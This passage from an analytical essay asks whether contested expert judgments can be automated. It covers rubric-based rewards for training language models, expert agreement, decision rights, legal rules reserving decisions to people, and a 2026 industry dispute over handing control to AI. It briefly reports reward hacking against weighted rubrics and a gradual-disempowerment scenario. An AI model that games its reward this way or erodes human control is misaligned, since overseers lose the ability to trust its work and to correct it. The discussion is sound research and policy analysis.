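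In the best version of Gunjal and colleagues' method, the judge model reads the criteria and their importance labels, then gives the answer a single rating instead of using a fixed weighted sum. They found that fixed weighted sums offered more control but could be brittle.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not require experts to write the criteria. The system, Rubric-ARM, consists of a model that writes a rubric for each question and a judge model that uses the rubric to choose the better of two answers. The two models take turns learning to reproduce the preferences marked in the training data. The judge averaged 74.8% accuracy on a range of tests, compared with 70.1% for an earlier rubric-based judge. A model trained with the judge's choices as a reward also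 beat one trained with a rival judge, RM-R1. The tests cover general conversation, writing and following instructions, so they are weak evidence about professional work.

In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this view more directly on Chinese law. They worked with legal experts to divide the quality of a legal answer into style, legal elements and chain of reasoning. For the elements, a judge model scores how well an answer handles the parties, facts, statutes and decision, and the reward is the average of the four scores. Rubric scores often tie, so they used them to assemble pairs of better and worse answers, then trained a separate reward model to tell the two apart. Training with that reward model raised the average score for legal elements by about six points, while a reward for correct final answers hardly changed it. The score for chain of reasoning rose much less,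 from 56.0 after ordinary training on examples to 56.4.

| Study and test | Starting point | Alternative reward | Rubric-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues, clinical conversations | not given | 31.7 (rating against a reference answer) | 35.9 |
| Xu and colleagues, instructions and chat | 46.8 | 52.3 (RM-R1) | 55.4 |
| Cai and colleagues, legal elements | 60.6 | 60.9 (correct final answer) | 66.7 |
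| Bansal and colleagues, finding documents | 71.9 | 68.0 (pass or fail) | 74.0 |

Bansal and colleagues present their method as one for financial services, but they trained and tested it on Natural Questions, a general question-answering dataset. Their model rewrites a user's question so that a search engine is more likely to return a passage containing the answer in its top three results. Training with the rubric-based reward beat training with the pass-or-fail reward by six points, but it beat leaving the question unchanged by only about two, because the pass-or-fail reward produced rewrites that worked worse than the original question.

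These results support the claim that rubrics can supply a useful reward where no simple check exists. They are weaker evidence about contested work, because most of the tests have agreed answers. In the Chinese legal test, for example, the model must name the right charge, cite the right article of law and predict the length of a sentence. Its accuracy on sentence length rose from 46.8% to 56.7%, meaning it matched the answer key more often. Two judges who disagree about how severely the law should punish theft could both accept that result.

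### How far experts agree

The case for rubrics depends on experts agreeing about the criteria. In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) tested this in law and finance. They recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks based on their work and 19,356 criteria for grading the answers. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and 10, with negative weights for faults. One task asks how a bank can keep its liquidity ratio above the legal minimum during a market shock without a forced sale of assets. An answer earns 10 points for defining the ratio correctly, 10 for giving at least three numerical warning signs, and 7 for recommending secured borrowing arranged in advance.

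Independent experts endorsed 93.9% of the criteria as well constructed, accurate and relevant, but they agreed less when they used criteria to grade answers. On 101 tasks, agreement between two experts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.589, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each expert marked half of the criteria as met, they would give the same mark about 79% of the time. The judge model that Akyürek and colleagues chose, o4-mini, agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.603. This suggests that a model can replace the expert grader without much loss, although the grading would still be only moderately reliable.

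Wang and colleagues found much closer agreement in ProfBench, which has 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. When additional experts repeated 1,127 of the marks, Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two graders) was 0.912. Tighter wording may explain part of the difference. Reviewers flagged 41.4% of the draft criteria as needing improvement at some stage, and some criteria require only that a report contain a specific statement. In a task about a vaccine-financing fund, for instance, the report must state that breaching the fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating.

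Judges also seem to agree less when a criterion calls for more judgment. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), two judge models graded the output of AI research assistants. They disagreed on 14–15% of the criteria about listing items or covering a subject in depth, and on 27.9% of those about critical analysis. Only one judge's grades showed a statistically significant difference between the top two assistants.

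Models still had much room to improve when these benchmarks came out. In 2025, GPT-5 had the top score on ProfBench, 65.9%. The best PRBench scores in November 2025 were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law, falling to 0.39 and 0.37 on the hardest tasks. These scores probably understate what current models can do, since Akyürek and colleagues found that newer models did consistently better.

High agreement on criteria is partly a result of how researchers select them. PRBench requires each criterion to be objective, meaning that most readers would agree on whether an answer meets it. This excludes a criterion such as "the advice is suitably cautious." "Recommends settling the case" could qualify, since anyone can see whether a memo does so. But a reviewer who would rather go to trial might reject it as inaccurate, so an author who wants the rubric to pass review has a reason to leave it out. The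 rubric can then reward considerations that the author and reviewer both accept, such as the cost of a trial and the chance of winning, without rewarding a recommendation to settle or to go to trial.

The selection is more explicit in *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal questions. Legal experts first agreed on standards for common situations, such as urgent deadlines and missing facts. Several experts then independently drafted criteria for each question, and reviewers merged the drafts into one rubric. Three models of different sizes also answered the questions. If scores did not rise with model size, the team revised the rubric, and it dropped questions it could not fix. The annotation cost about $154,000 for 872 questions, or roughly $177 each, which supports the claim that expert standards can be written down affordably.

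These are sensible ways to build a test of ability, but they tend to exclude contested criteria. A criterion that only one expert believes in may be dropped in the merger. A question may look defective if the better answer depends on the reader's priorities, because there is then little reason to expect larger models to score higher on it. The 93.9% figure therefore shows that experts accept most of the criteria their colleagues write under such rules, but it does not measure how much of professional quality those criteria cover.

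### When the weights decide

Even complete agreement on the criteria can leave the choice between two answers open. Suppose two lawyers are reviewing drafts of a supply contract for a small manufacturer. They accept three criteria: the draft limits the manufacturer's liability, it complies with the law, and the buyer will sign it without further negotiation. The buyer dislikes the limit on liability, so no draft can meet all three. Draft X limits liability and complies with the law, while draft Y complies with the law and will get a quick signature. The lawyers agree on all of these marks but weight the criteria differently:

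| | Limits liability | Complies with the law | Quick signature | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious lawyer's weights | 8 | 5 | 3 | 13 ÷ 16 = 0.81 | 8 ÷ 16 = 0.50 |
| Commercial lawyer's weights | 3 | 5 | 8 | 8 ÷ 16 = 0.50 | 13 ÷ 16 = 0.81 |

These lawyers would have a perfect kappa of 1 in a study of agreement between graders, yet training on their two sets of weights would push a model toward opposite drafts. Compliance with the law adds the same amount to both drafts' scores, so the ranking depends only on whether limiting liability counts for more than a quick signature. Averaging the lawyers' weights gives 5.5 for limiting liability, 5 for compliance and 5.5 for a quick signature, so the drafts tie. This doesn't settle whether averaging is a fair way to combine people's preferences.

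The two lawyers would have no dispute if the buyer were willing to accept the limit on liability, because a draft could then meet all three criteria and score 1 under any positive weights. More generally, an answer that meets every criterion another meets, and at least one more, wins under any positive weights. Weights can change which answer wins only when each answer meets a criterion the other does not.

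This favors the defenders of rubrics, because in much professional work a more complete answer is better. It may also explain why the trained model's score rose slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%, when Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their medical rubrics. A thorough medical answer can often satisfy most of the criteria at once, so the relative importance of each may not matter much.

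Better statistics can improve the weights when the criteria all measure the same thing. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, note that fixed points reflect how much each criterion should count, not how well it separates the answers being graded. They replace the points with a model from educational testing, which uses the pattern of marks to estimate an answer's underlying quality. Across four test sets, this raised the average score by 1.7 points over standard GRPO. But the method assumes that every criterion is a sign of one shared quality. Limiting liability and getting a quick signature are competing aims in the contract, so the lawyers cannot use the method to decide which should come first.

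Adding up points is itself a choice about how to combine criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of clinical advice, warns that a weighted sum lets a model make up for missing a critical point by meeting several easy ones, a form of reward hacking. It proposes grouping the criteria and giving credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Such a rule makes sense for an emergency referral, which most doctors would regard as indispensable. For the contract, the dispute would only shift to which criterion should be compulsory, since requiring the limit on liability rules out draft Y and requiring a quick signature rules out draft X.

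The best version from Gunjal and colleagues leaves the weighting to a judge model, which makes the choice of weights harder to see. The judge still has to rate one draft above the other or call them equal. If the importance labels do not determine the rating, it will depend on priorities the judge acquired in its own training, which neither lawyer can find in the rubric.

### Letting the client choose

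Defenders of rubrics have a good reply, which is that the client can set the weights. The manufacturer knows whether a lawsuit would ruin it or whether it will run out of cash next month without the order. Lawyers already ask clients about such things before they draft a contract. Developers write a separate rubric for each question, so they can change its weights to match the priorities stated in the request. A model trained on requests with many different priorities could learn to follow whichever ones it receives. The developer would not have to decide whether caution is better than speed, and the judge model would only have to check whether the draft suits this client. PRBench already includes criteria for whether an answer fits the user's role and personal situation.

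This would turn many contested tasks into tasks of following instructions. It works best when one person both sets the standard and lives with the result, as with the picture for a birthday card. The manufacturer may still struggle to express its priorities as numbers, and may discover them only when it sees the two drafts. The system could show the manufacturer both drafts and ask it to pick one, but then a person would make the final decision in each case, so the task would be only partly automated. Full automation requires the client to state its priorities in advance and accept the drafts that follow from them.

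The reply is weaker when people other than the client bear the consequences. In the release example, the company is the client, so a system that followed the company's weights would release the product, and the customers' advocate would have no say. Letting the client set the weights settles the dispute only if the people affected accept the client's right to decide.

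## The view that the obstacle is the right to decide

On this view, a machine may analyze a contested choice as well as anyone and still lack the decision right, which is the recognized authority to settle a matter and answer for the result. The philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, distinguishes the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. Many people may have the ability to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election under the Constitution.

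The distinction hardly matters where everyone agrees on the standard. People accept a calculator's answer without asking who authorized it, because anyone can check the sum. In the release example, however, no later event could show whether a dollar of harm to customers should have counted once or three times. The customers' advocate therefore has no reason to accept the owner's decision as correct. The advocate may still accept it because the owner was entitled to make it, listened to the objection and will have to pay if the system fails. A better forecast would not provide any of these reasons. If this view is right, cheaper checks and better rubrics will not remove the obstacle.

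### Organizations as coalitions

Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, applies this reasoning to firms in *The task is not the job* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Silicon Continent. He is responding to a prediction by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI will eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Part of his response concerns the economics of bundled tasks, and the rest concerns authority.

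Garicano describes organizations as coalitions of people with legitimate but conflicting goals. Marketing wants to buy advertisements, engineers want more computing power, lawyers want more procedures, and the finance department wants everyone to spend less. They cannot all have their way, so someone has to decide who loses.

Rules and contracts settle some of these conflicts in advance, but never all. In Garicano's example, a construction contract sets delivery for March but doesn't cover what happens when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. The manager decides, using what the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore called residual rights, the authority over whatever the contract leaves open. In their theory of the firm, these rights belong to whoever owns the asset. Garicano calls exercising them an institutional task, not a cognitive one, and argues that whoever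 does it must have relevant private knowledge, bear the consequences and make the decision legitimate.

People share this kind of knowledge only with someone they trust. An engineer might tell a manager over lunch that a project could survive with two fewer people, but would never write it in a planning document, where it would weaken the team's case for funding. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of a talk Garicano gave in July, lists this first among the reasons why AI cannot hold authority. It is probably the reason least likely to last, because it depends on whom people trust. Some employees might confide in a machine more readily than in their boss, though probably not if they knew the boss could read the log.

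A manager can face consequences for a decision, such as being fired by the firm, sued by a customer or blamed by the public. Garicano gives the example of the audio company Sonos, which dismissed its chief executive after a failed product launch. An AI agent has no career to lose, but a court can still order the company that runs it to pay damages, whether or not an employee approved the harmful decision. The need for somebody to bear consequences is therefore a reason for the agent to have an answerable owner, but a much weaker reason for a person to review every case.

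Legitimacy matters most for contested work. Garicano thinks organizations hold so many meetings because meetings are "rituals of procedural fairness". A process that seems fair, run by someone who will answer for the result, reconciles people to decisions that go against them. According to the summary of the talk, people who cannot judge an outcome judge the process instead. This fits the release example well, where the parties have no agreed way to judge the outcome. Experiments could test this psychological claim, but the essay offers none. A junior employee whose manager has favorites might think a machine's decision fairer.

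Garicano concedes that AI could acquire this standing "in principle". The institutions that let managers hold authority, including corporate registries, professional licensing and courts that can compel testimony, took centuries to build. AI has no equivalent yet, and Garicano concludes that some human will have to hold the residual rights until it does.

That conclusion still leaves room for full automation, because a person can hold the right to decide without making each decision. The construction firm could let a program settle every clash over access to a wall, with the manager stepping in only when a tradesperson complains. The manager would still hold the residual rights and could overrule or replace the program at any time, but the task would be fully automated because no person approves each decision. Garicano's argument is therefore a good reason to expect people to remain at the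 top of organizations, but a weaker reason to expect them to take part in every contested task.

### Weizenbaum and Moor on what computers ought to decide

Older arguments for reserving decisions to people were moral. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the best-known one in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In a passage that Moor quotes, Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may sometimes even reach "correct" ones, but he objects that they will always do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept." He argues that computers are outsiders to human affairs, so any basis they use will be inappropriate to the setting.

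Moor replies that this confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A visiting physician may know little of a community's customs and still treat its infections better than anyone who lives there. Whether a computer can decide well is an empirical question, which people can answer by examining its record and the reasons it gives. For decisions with "clear standards", such as picking the winner of a horse race, the record is enough. For decisions with "fuzzy standards", which are hard to class as correct or incorrect, the reasons matter more. Moor's example is MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended antibiotics and could explain each recommendation. In an early evaluation, experts found its advice acceptable in 75% of cases, although they sometimes disagreed about which therapy was right.

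Moor's reply answers Weizenbaum's claim about competence but does not rule out a claim about power. A defendant could admit that a machine had weighed the precedents more carefully than any judge and still object to receiving a prison sentence from it. Moor agrees that there may be good reasons to deny outsiders, however competent, the power to make some decisions.

To find out which decisions those are, Moor tries three rules and rejects each:

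- *Computers should never make decisions that people want to make.* A computer that diagnosed disease far better than doctors could save many lives, which would outweigh the doctors' wish to decide.
- *Computers should never make decisions that people can make more competently.* Some work is so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it justifies a somewhat worse result.
- *Computers should never make decisions that people cannot override.* If computers drove more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever passengers took over, there would be a strong case for locking the controls.

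Moor accepts the rule that computers should never decide what people's basic goals and values should be, or which of them take priority. People use these goals to judge every other decision and have no more basic goals by which to judge a change to them. Moor expects people to lose little by following the rule, because basic goals stay fairly constant and people rarely decide to change them.

The part of Moor's rule about priorities is hard to apply. The owner and the customers' advocate both value profit and safety, but they disagree about how to weigh the two. Similar disagreements come up every week in hospitals, courts and planning offices. A strict reading of the rule would keep machines out of a large part of professional work, while a looser one, covering only a society's most general commitments, would let a machine make the release decision. Moor also writes of "our" goals as though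 people had already agreed on their order.

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, objects to the rule on different grounds. The rule requires keeping computers from choosing values, but Johnson (2025) argues in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* that nobody can do this, because values are intertwined with computer decision making.

In the same essay, Moor argued that a computer can cause an outcome without being legally or morally responsible for it, so people have a continuing duty to ask how competent it is and why it should be deciding at all. He warned that economic incentives could pressure them to stop asking.

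### What the rules reserve to a person

Some legal and administrative rules already reserve decisions for people, but these rules are narrower than a general ban on machines deciding contested matters.

The closest match to the release example is the *Risk Management Framework* of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes security standards for federal computer systems. Before an agency switches on a system, the framework requires a senior official, called the authorizing official, to determine whether the security and privacy risk is acceptable. NIST's glossary defines the role by the authority to "formally assume responsibility" for operating a system at an acceptable level of risk. *Special Publication 800-37, Revision 2*, which sets out the process, lets the official delegate much of the preparation but not the acceptance of risk.

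This is risk acceptance in the sense used earlier, and NIST separates it from analysis much as Moor separates power from ability. Assessors can use any software to test the system and report its weaknesses, and the official then signs for the system as a whole. Once the system is running, this rule allows it to approve thousands of applications a day without anyone looking at them.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. An organization may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organization relies on a contract or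 on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. In those cases, the first decision can be fully automated, and a human has to intervene only afterwards, if the person asks. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

The EU may soon loosen its restrictions on automated decisions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the existing article as a general ban with listed exceptions, and objects that the European Commission wants to move away from the ban and make such decisions easier. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) reads the proposal similarly. Under the Commission's wording, an organization could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*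 that the member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026 and that talks on a final text will follow. The existing article applies until those talks produce a new law.

US law on "inherently governmental" functions comes closest to naming contested criteria. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines these as functions so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform them. They include work that requires discretion in applying government authority or value judgments in making decisions for the government, but not gathering information or advising officials. An earlier edition of NIST's security controls, reproduced in Tenable's *Security Authorization*, applied the same idea to accepting risk, which it called "an inherently federal responsibility" that only federal employees could carry out.

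| Rule | Reserved to a person | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-37 | A senior official accepts the risk of operating a system | Testing and analysis; the decisions the system makes once it runs |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Review on request, where automation rests on a contract or consent | The first decision, if one of the exceptions applies |
| Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act | Federal employees exercise discretion and make value judgments | Gathering information and giving advice |

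The 1998 act requires agencies to list each year the activities that are not inherently governmental, so that they can consider contracting them out. It draws a line between federal employees and contractors, and has no provision on software. If an employee runs a program that weighs the competing considerations and issues the result, it is unclear whether the employee or the program has performed the function. The rules are good evidence that institutions treat analysis and authority as separable. Legislatures can rewrite them, however, so they do little to show that authority must stay with people. Governments have already automated many public decisions.

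### Machines predict and people weigh

A popular compromise leaves factual questions to machines and value questions to people. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb developed it in *Prediction Machines* (2018). They divide a decision into prediction, which fills in missing information, and judgment, which determines how much each possible outcome is worth. AI lowers the cost of prediction, and this makes judgment more valuable because the two are used together, much as cheaper coffee raises the demand for sugar.

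Suppose a bank has to decide whether to block a card payment that may be fraudulent. Letting a fraud through costs *L*, and blocking an honest customer costs *A* in annoyance and lost business. If the probability of fraud is *p*, blocking is better when *p × L* is greater than *(1 − p) × A*, which means:

*block when p > A ÷ (A + L)*

A fraud costs $200. If the bank puts the annoyance of blocking a legitimate payment at $20, it should block any payment with more than a 9% chance of fraud. If it puts the annoyance at $50, the threshold is 20%. When the machine estimates a 15% chance of fraud, the bank should therefore block the payment under the first figure and allow it under the second. A person has to choose that figure.

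A person doesn't have to supply the judgment each time, however. Agrawal and colleagues accept that a firm can write its judgments down in advance, and that a machine with enough examples can learn to predict what people would have judged. A bank that fixes *A* at $20 on Monday can let the system block payments all week. The division of labor specifies who should supply the values, but it doesn't require anyone to approve each decision.

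It also assumes that prediction is free of values, which the philosopher Richard Rudner had denied in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner argued that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts or rejects one must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and this requires judging how bad a mistake would be. We demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

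A fraud detector that reports only "fraud" or "no fraud" is open to this objection. Whoever set its threshold, at 9%, 20% or another figure, also decided how much weight to give to annoying honest customers.

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, answered in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probability and let others act on it. Jeffrey added that no single threshold for acceptance could be right, because one hypothesis has many uses. The evidence that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus might be good enough to justify giving it to animals but not to children. Rudner had anticipated the proposal to report probabilities and objected that reporting a probability of 15% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 15%. For Jeffrey, having a degree of belief in something is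 different from accepting a claim about that degree.

Jeffrey's argument seems stronger for forecasts. A machine that reports 15% leaves the choice of threshold to the bank, and two banks with different priorities can use the same number. But somebody must first choose what to forecast. The engineers who put the chance of "failure" at 1% have already decided what counts as a failure. If they left out a fault that makes each customer lose an afternoon's work, the estimate would omit that loss, whatever weight the customers' advocate gave it. The parties can fix this by first agreeing on a list of outcomes, but they may contest that list too.

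A second limit matters more as AI systems move from answering questions to carrying out whole projects. A system that spends a day preparing a merger report makes hundreds of decisions of the kind Rudner described, such as whether a source is reliable enough to cite, whether a discrepancy is too small to mention, and whether it has searched for long enough. It could report a probability for each, but no one would have time to read them all.

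### When a person approves everything

Many organizations would answer that a person signs off on the result. But whether that person actually decides depends on what information they can see and how much time they have to review it.

Suppose a loan officer receives 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day, and 2% of them are mistaken. A full check takes half an hour, so the officer can do only 16 a day. The officer will find about one mistake every three days and sign off on about eleven others in that time. When the criteria are contested, a recommendation can also be free of mistakes but give a factor a weight that the officer would reject if it were visible.

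The independent researcher Luke Walton describes this second problem in *The Decision No One Authored* (2026). A person may be able to override a system, and answer for the outcome afterwards, without ever judging the values the decision depends on. Suppose the release system recommends release because it gave the customers' harm a weight of 1, and a manager who would have chosen 3 approves the recommendation. The manager controlled the decision, in the sense of being free to stop it, but the weight came from whoever built the system.

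In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under Article 22 if lenders draw strongly on the score when they decide whether to lend. A bank therefore cannot avoid the article simply by having an employee sign off on the algorithm's result.

The obvious remedy is to have the system report the contested part separately. The release system could give its forecast, the harm to customers, the lost business and the break-even weight. The manager would then have to decide whether the harm counts for more than twice as much as the lost business. That is a real decision, though it might take only a few minutes, and it leaves the task only partly automated.

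Firms may find it costly to keep the person attentive. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organization that can let either an employee or an AI system make the final choice. The AI's choice may match the organization's aims more closely, but an employee who expects to decide has more reason to find out what each option would lead to. An organization that wants this effort is more likely to give the employee the authority. It may also invest less in making the AI reliable, or even adopt an AI that could be biased. The model suggests that genuine human judgment can require a worse AI, or at least one that people trust less, and a firm under pressure to cut costs has little reason to pay for that.

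### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies began to quarrel publicly over the right to decide on November 25, 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Madison Mills (2026) reported for Axios that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Mills relied on unnamed sources for this, and on past remarks for the views of Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In a February interview, Amodei had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they decided worse.

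According to Mills, supporters of this view reason that once AI demonstrably prevents disasters or cures diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They point to self-driving cars. Moor's argument for locking the controls is similar.

Without naming Anthropic, rival executives had criticized the idea of a handover to AI. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Castro reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, 2026) that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month.

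Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He distinguished letting AI govern, which he too called "a terrible idea", from letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his view on those tasks was "mixed". He accepted that some uses might need limits, including using AI to build its successors. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The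 Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (quoted in Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). The charge has some merit. In June, Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" and that a key role for people will be deciding what is worth doing, but the same document makes an automated AI researcher one of OpenAI's three main goals. On November 30, however, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went beyond slogans in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

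Both companies say that people should keep the right to govern, and both are automating as much work as they can. The Harvard Crimson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* that Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in a lecture that many in the industry share an intuition that people will inevitably lose that right, without agreeing that this would be good. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without anyone choosing it. Competition pushes decision-makers to reduce human involvement, and those who resist are replaced by those who don't. The strength of this argument depends on how far laws like Article 22 can bind every competitor at once.

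Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful for driving, where nearly everyone wants fewer deaths, but it is harder to apply to dispatching ambulances. A system might cut a county's average response time from nine minutes to eight by stationing more crews in town, while the wait in outlying villages rose from 14 minutes to 20. Dispatch is a specific, life-critical task, and a machine may well outperform people at it. But it also involves deciding whose emergencies matter more, which the villagers would consider a form of governing.

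## The view that institutions settle the criteria and then automate

A county can automate ambulance dispatch without its villagers' consent. The elected board can adopt a rule, such as keeping the average response time as short as possible while no village waits more than 18 minutes, and software can then send out every crew. Some villagers will still think 18 minutes is too long, but dispatch will be fully automated.

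If institutions usually settle the criteria first, contested criteria seldom delay automation for long. An authority picks a standard, programmers encode it, and a machine applies it to every case. Tax software calculates millions of bills even though the public has never agreed on what a fair tax is. In the release example, the owner and the customers' advocate may never agree on how much a dollar of harm to customers should count. A regulator could set the weight at 2.5, and any company with the same figures would then have to delay its release. People would make the contested choice once, when they wrote the rule, rather than in each case.

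### Why officials adopt numerical rules

The historian Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) gives a reason to expect such rules where disagreement is strong. Porter argues that numerical rules spread mainly because outsiders distrust experts, and less because science demands precision. An official suspected of favoritism can point to a rule that anyone could have applied. In *Culture of Objectivity*, Porter (1996) adds that tacit knowledge works best in close-knit groups, while explicit, impersonal methods suit larger publics.

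The experts Porter describes differed in how much pressure they could withstand. British actuaries in the nineteenth century successfully resisted demands to spell out the criteria behind their decisions. American accountants were less successful. Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024) recounts that their professional institute wrote standards for its members to stop outsiders from imposing their own. The standards were controversial, and one accountant, Walter Wilcox, objected in 1941 that cost is "a very elusive concept". Government engineers in France and the United States had to help decide which public works deserved money, and politicians would not just defer to their judgment. The US Army's engineers were responsible for much of the rise of cost-benefit analysis.

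If Porter is right, a dispute over criteria can make automation more likely. It gives officials a motive to replace judgment with a written rule, which is what Autor, Levy and Murnane thought a computer needed. But the actuaries' success suggests that the outcome also depends on whether a profession can refuse the rule. Judges, senior doctors and chief executives are better able to do so than benefits clerks, so they may keep their discretion longer even if the clerks' decisions are just as contested. Porter's history also covers only a few professions, and it is about people following rules rather than computers.

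### The price of a small risk of death

People can agree on every fact about a dangerous road and still disagree about how much to spend to make it safer. US agencies settle this with a standard figure called the value of a statistical life. According to a Consumer Product Safety Commission notice in the Federal Register (2026), the figure represents what a person would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average.

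The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) uses a value of $14.2 million per statistical life for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department's first value, set in 1993, was $2.5 million, according to its *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008). Under a method the department adopted in 2013, analysts update the value each year for inflation and changes in real income.

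Once the figure is fixed, a crash barrier that prevents one death is worth building at $12 million but not at $16 million. The analyst doesn't have to decide what a life is worth, and a program could make the comparison. The US Department of Transportation says agencies express costs and benefits in money to "demonstrate the faithful execution of their responsibilities to the public", which is close to Porter's explanation.

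The figure is still disputed. In April 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that set the value for people under 18 at $26 million, twice the adult value, for use in checking how far a result depends on its assumptions. A crib standard that cost $20 million for each child it saved would pass at that value but fail at the adult one. The commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026, objecting that the evidence came from only four surveys, that a person's value would halve on their eighteenth birthday, and that the agency would appear to be inflating benefits to justify regulation.

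Better surveys could resolve the complaint about evidence, but not whether a government ought to value lives by what people would pay to protect them. The same notice describes the outcry when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used a lower value for people over 65 in a 2003 analysis. Agencies have since avoided using a lower value for that group.

In January 2026 the EPA went further and stopped giving a dollar value to the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone in the air, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). The EPA gave a factual reason, that its earlier estimates had given a false sense of precision, but Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong* disputes this. Under President Biden, the agency had put the health benefits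 of reducing fine particles at up to $77 for every dollar spent, according to Newsday. A program could apply either method equally well, so the dispute over which one to use does little to protect the analyst's job.

### Two measures of a fair risk score

COMPAS, a tool from the American company Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica concluded that it was biased against Black defendants, and Northpointe disputed this. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains how both could be right about the numbers. Her data cover 6,150 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, who received scores in 2013 and 2014, and include whether each reoffended within two years.

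ProPublica compared error rates for Black and white defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely to have a low-risk score. By this measure, which Chouldechova calls error rate balance, a fair tool makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both groups.

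Northpointe judged COMPAS by predictive parity, which requires that the same share of defendants scored as high-risk go on to reoffend in each group. COMPAS met this requirement at the cutoffs that mattered in practice.

No adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied both measures, because the groups had different base rates. The base rate is the share of a group that reoffends, and it was 51% for Black defendants in the data and 39% for white defendants. Chouldechova links the base rate to the errors with an identity:

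*FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)*

Here *p* is the base rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of high-risk labels that are correct. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly labels high risk.

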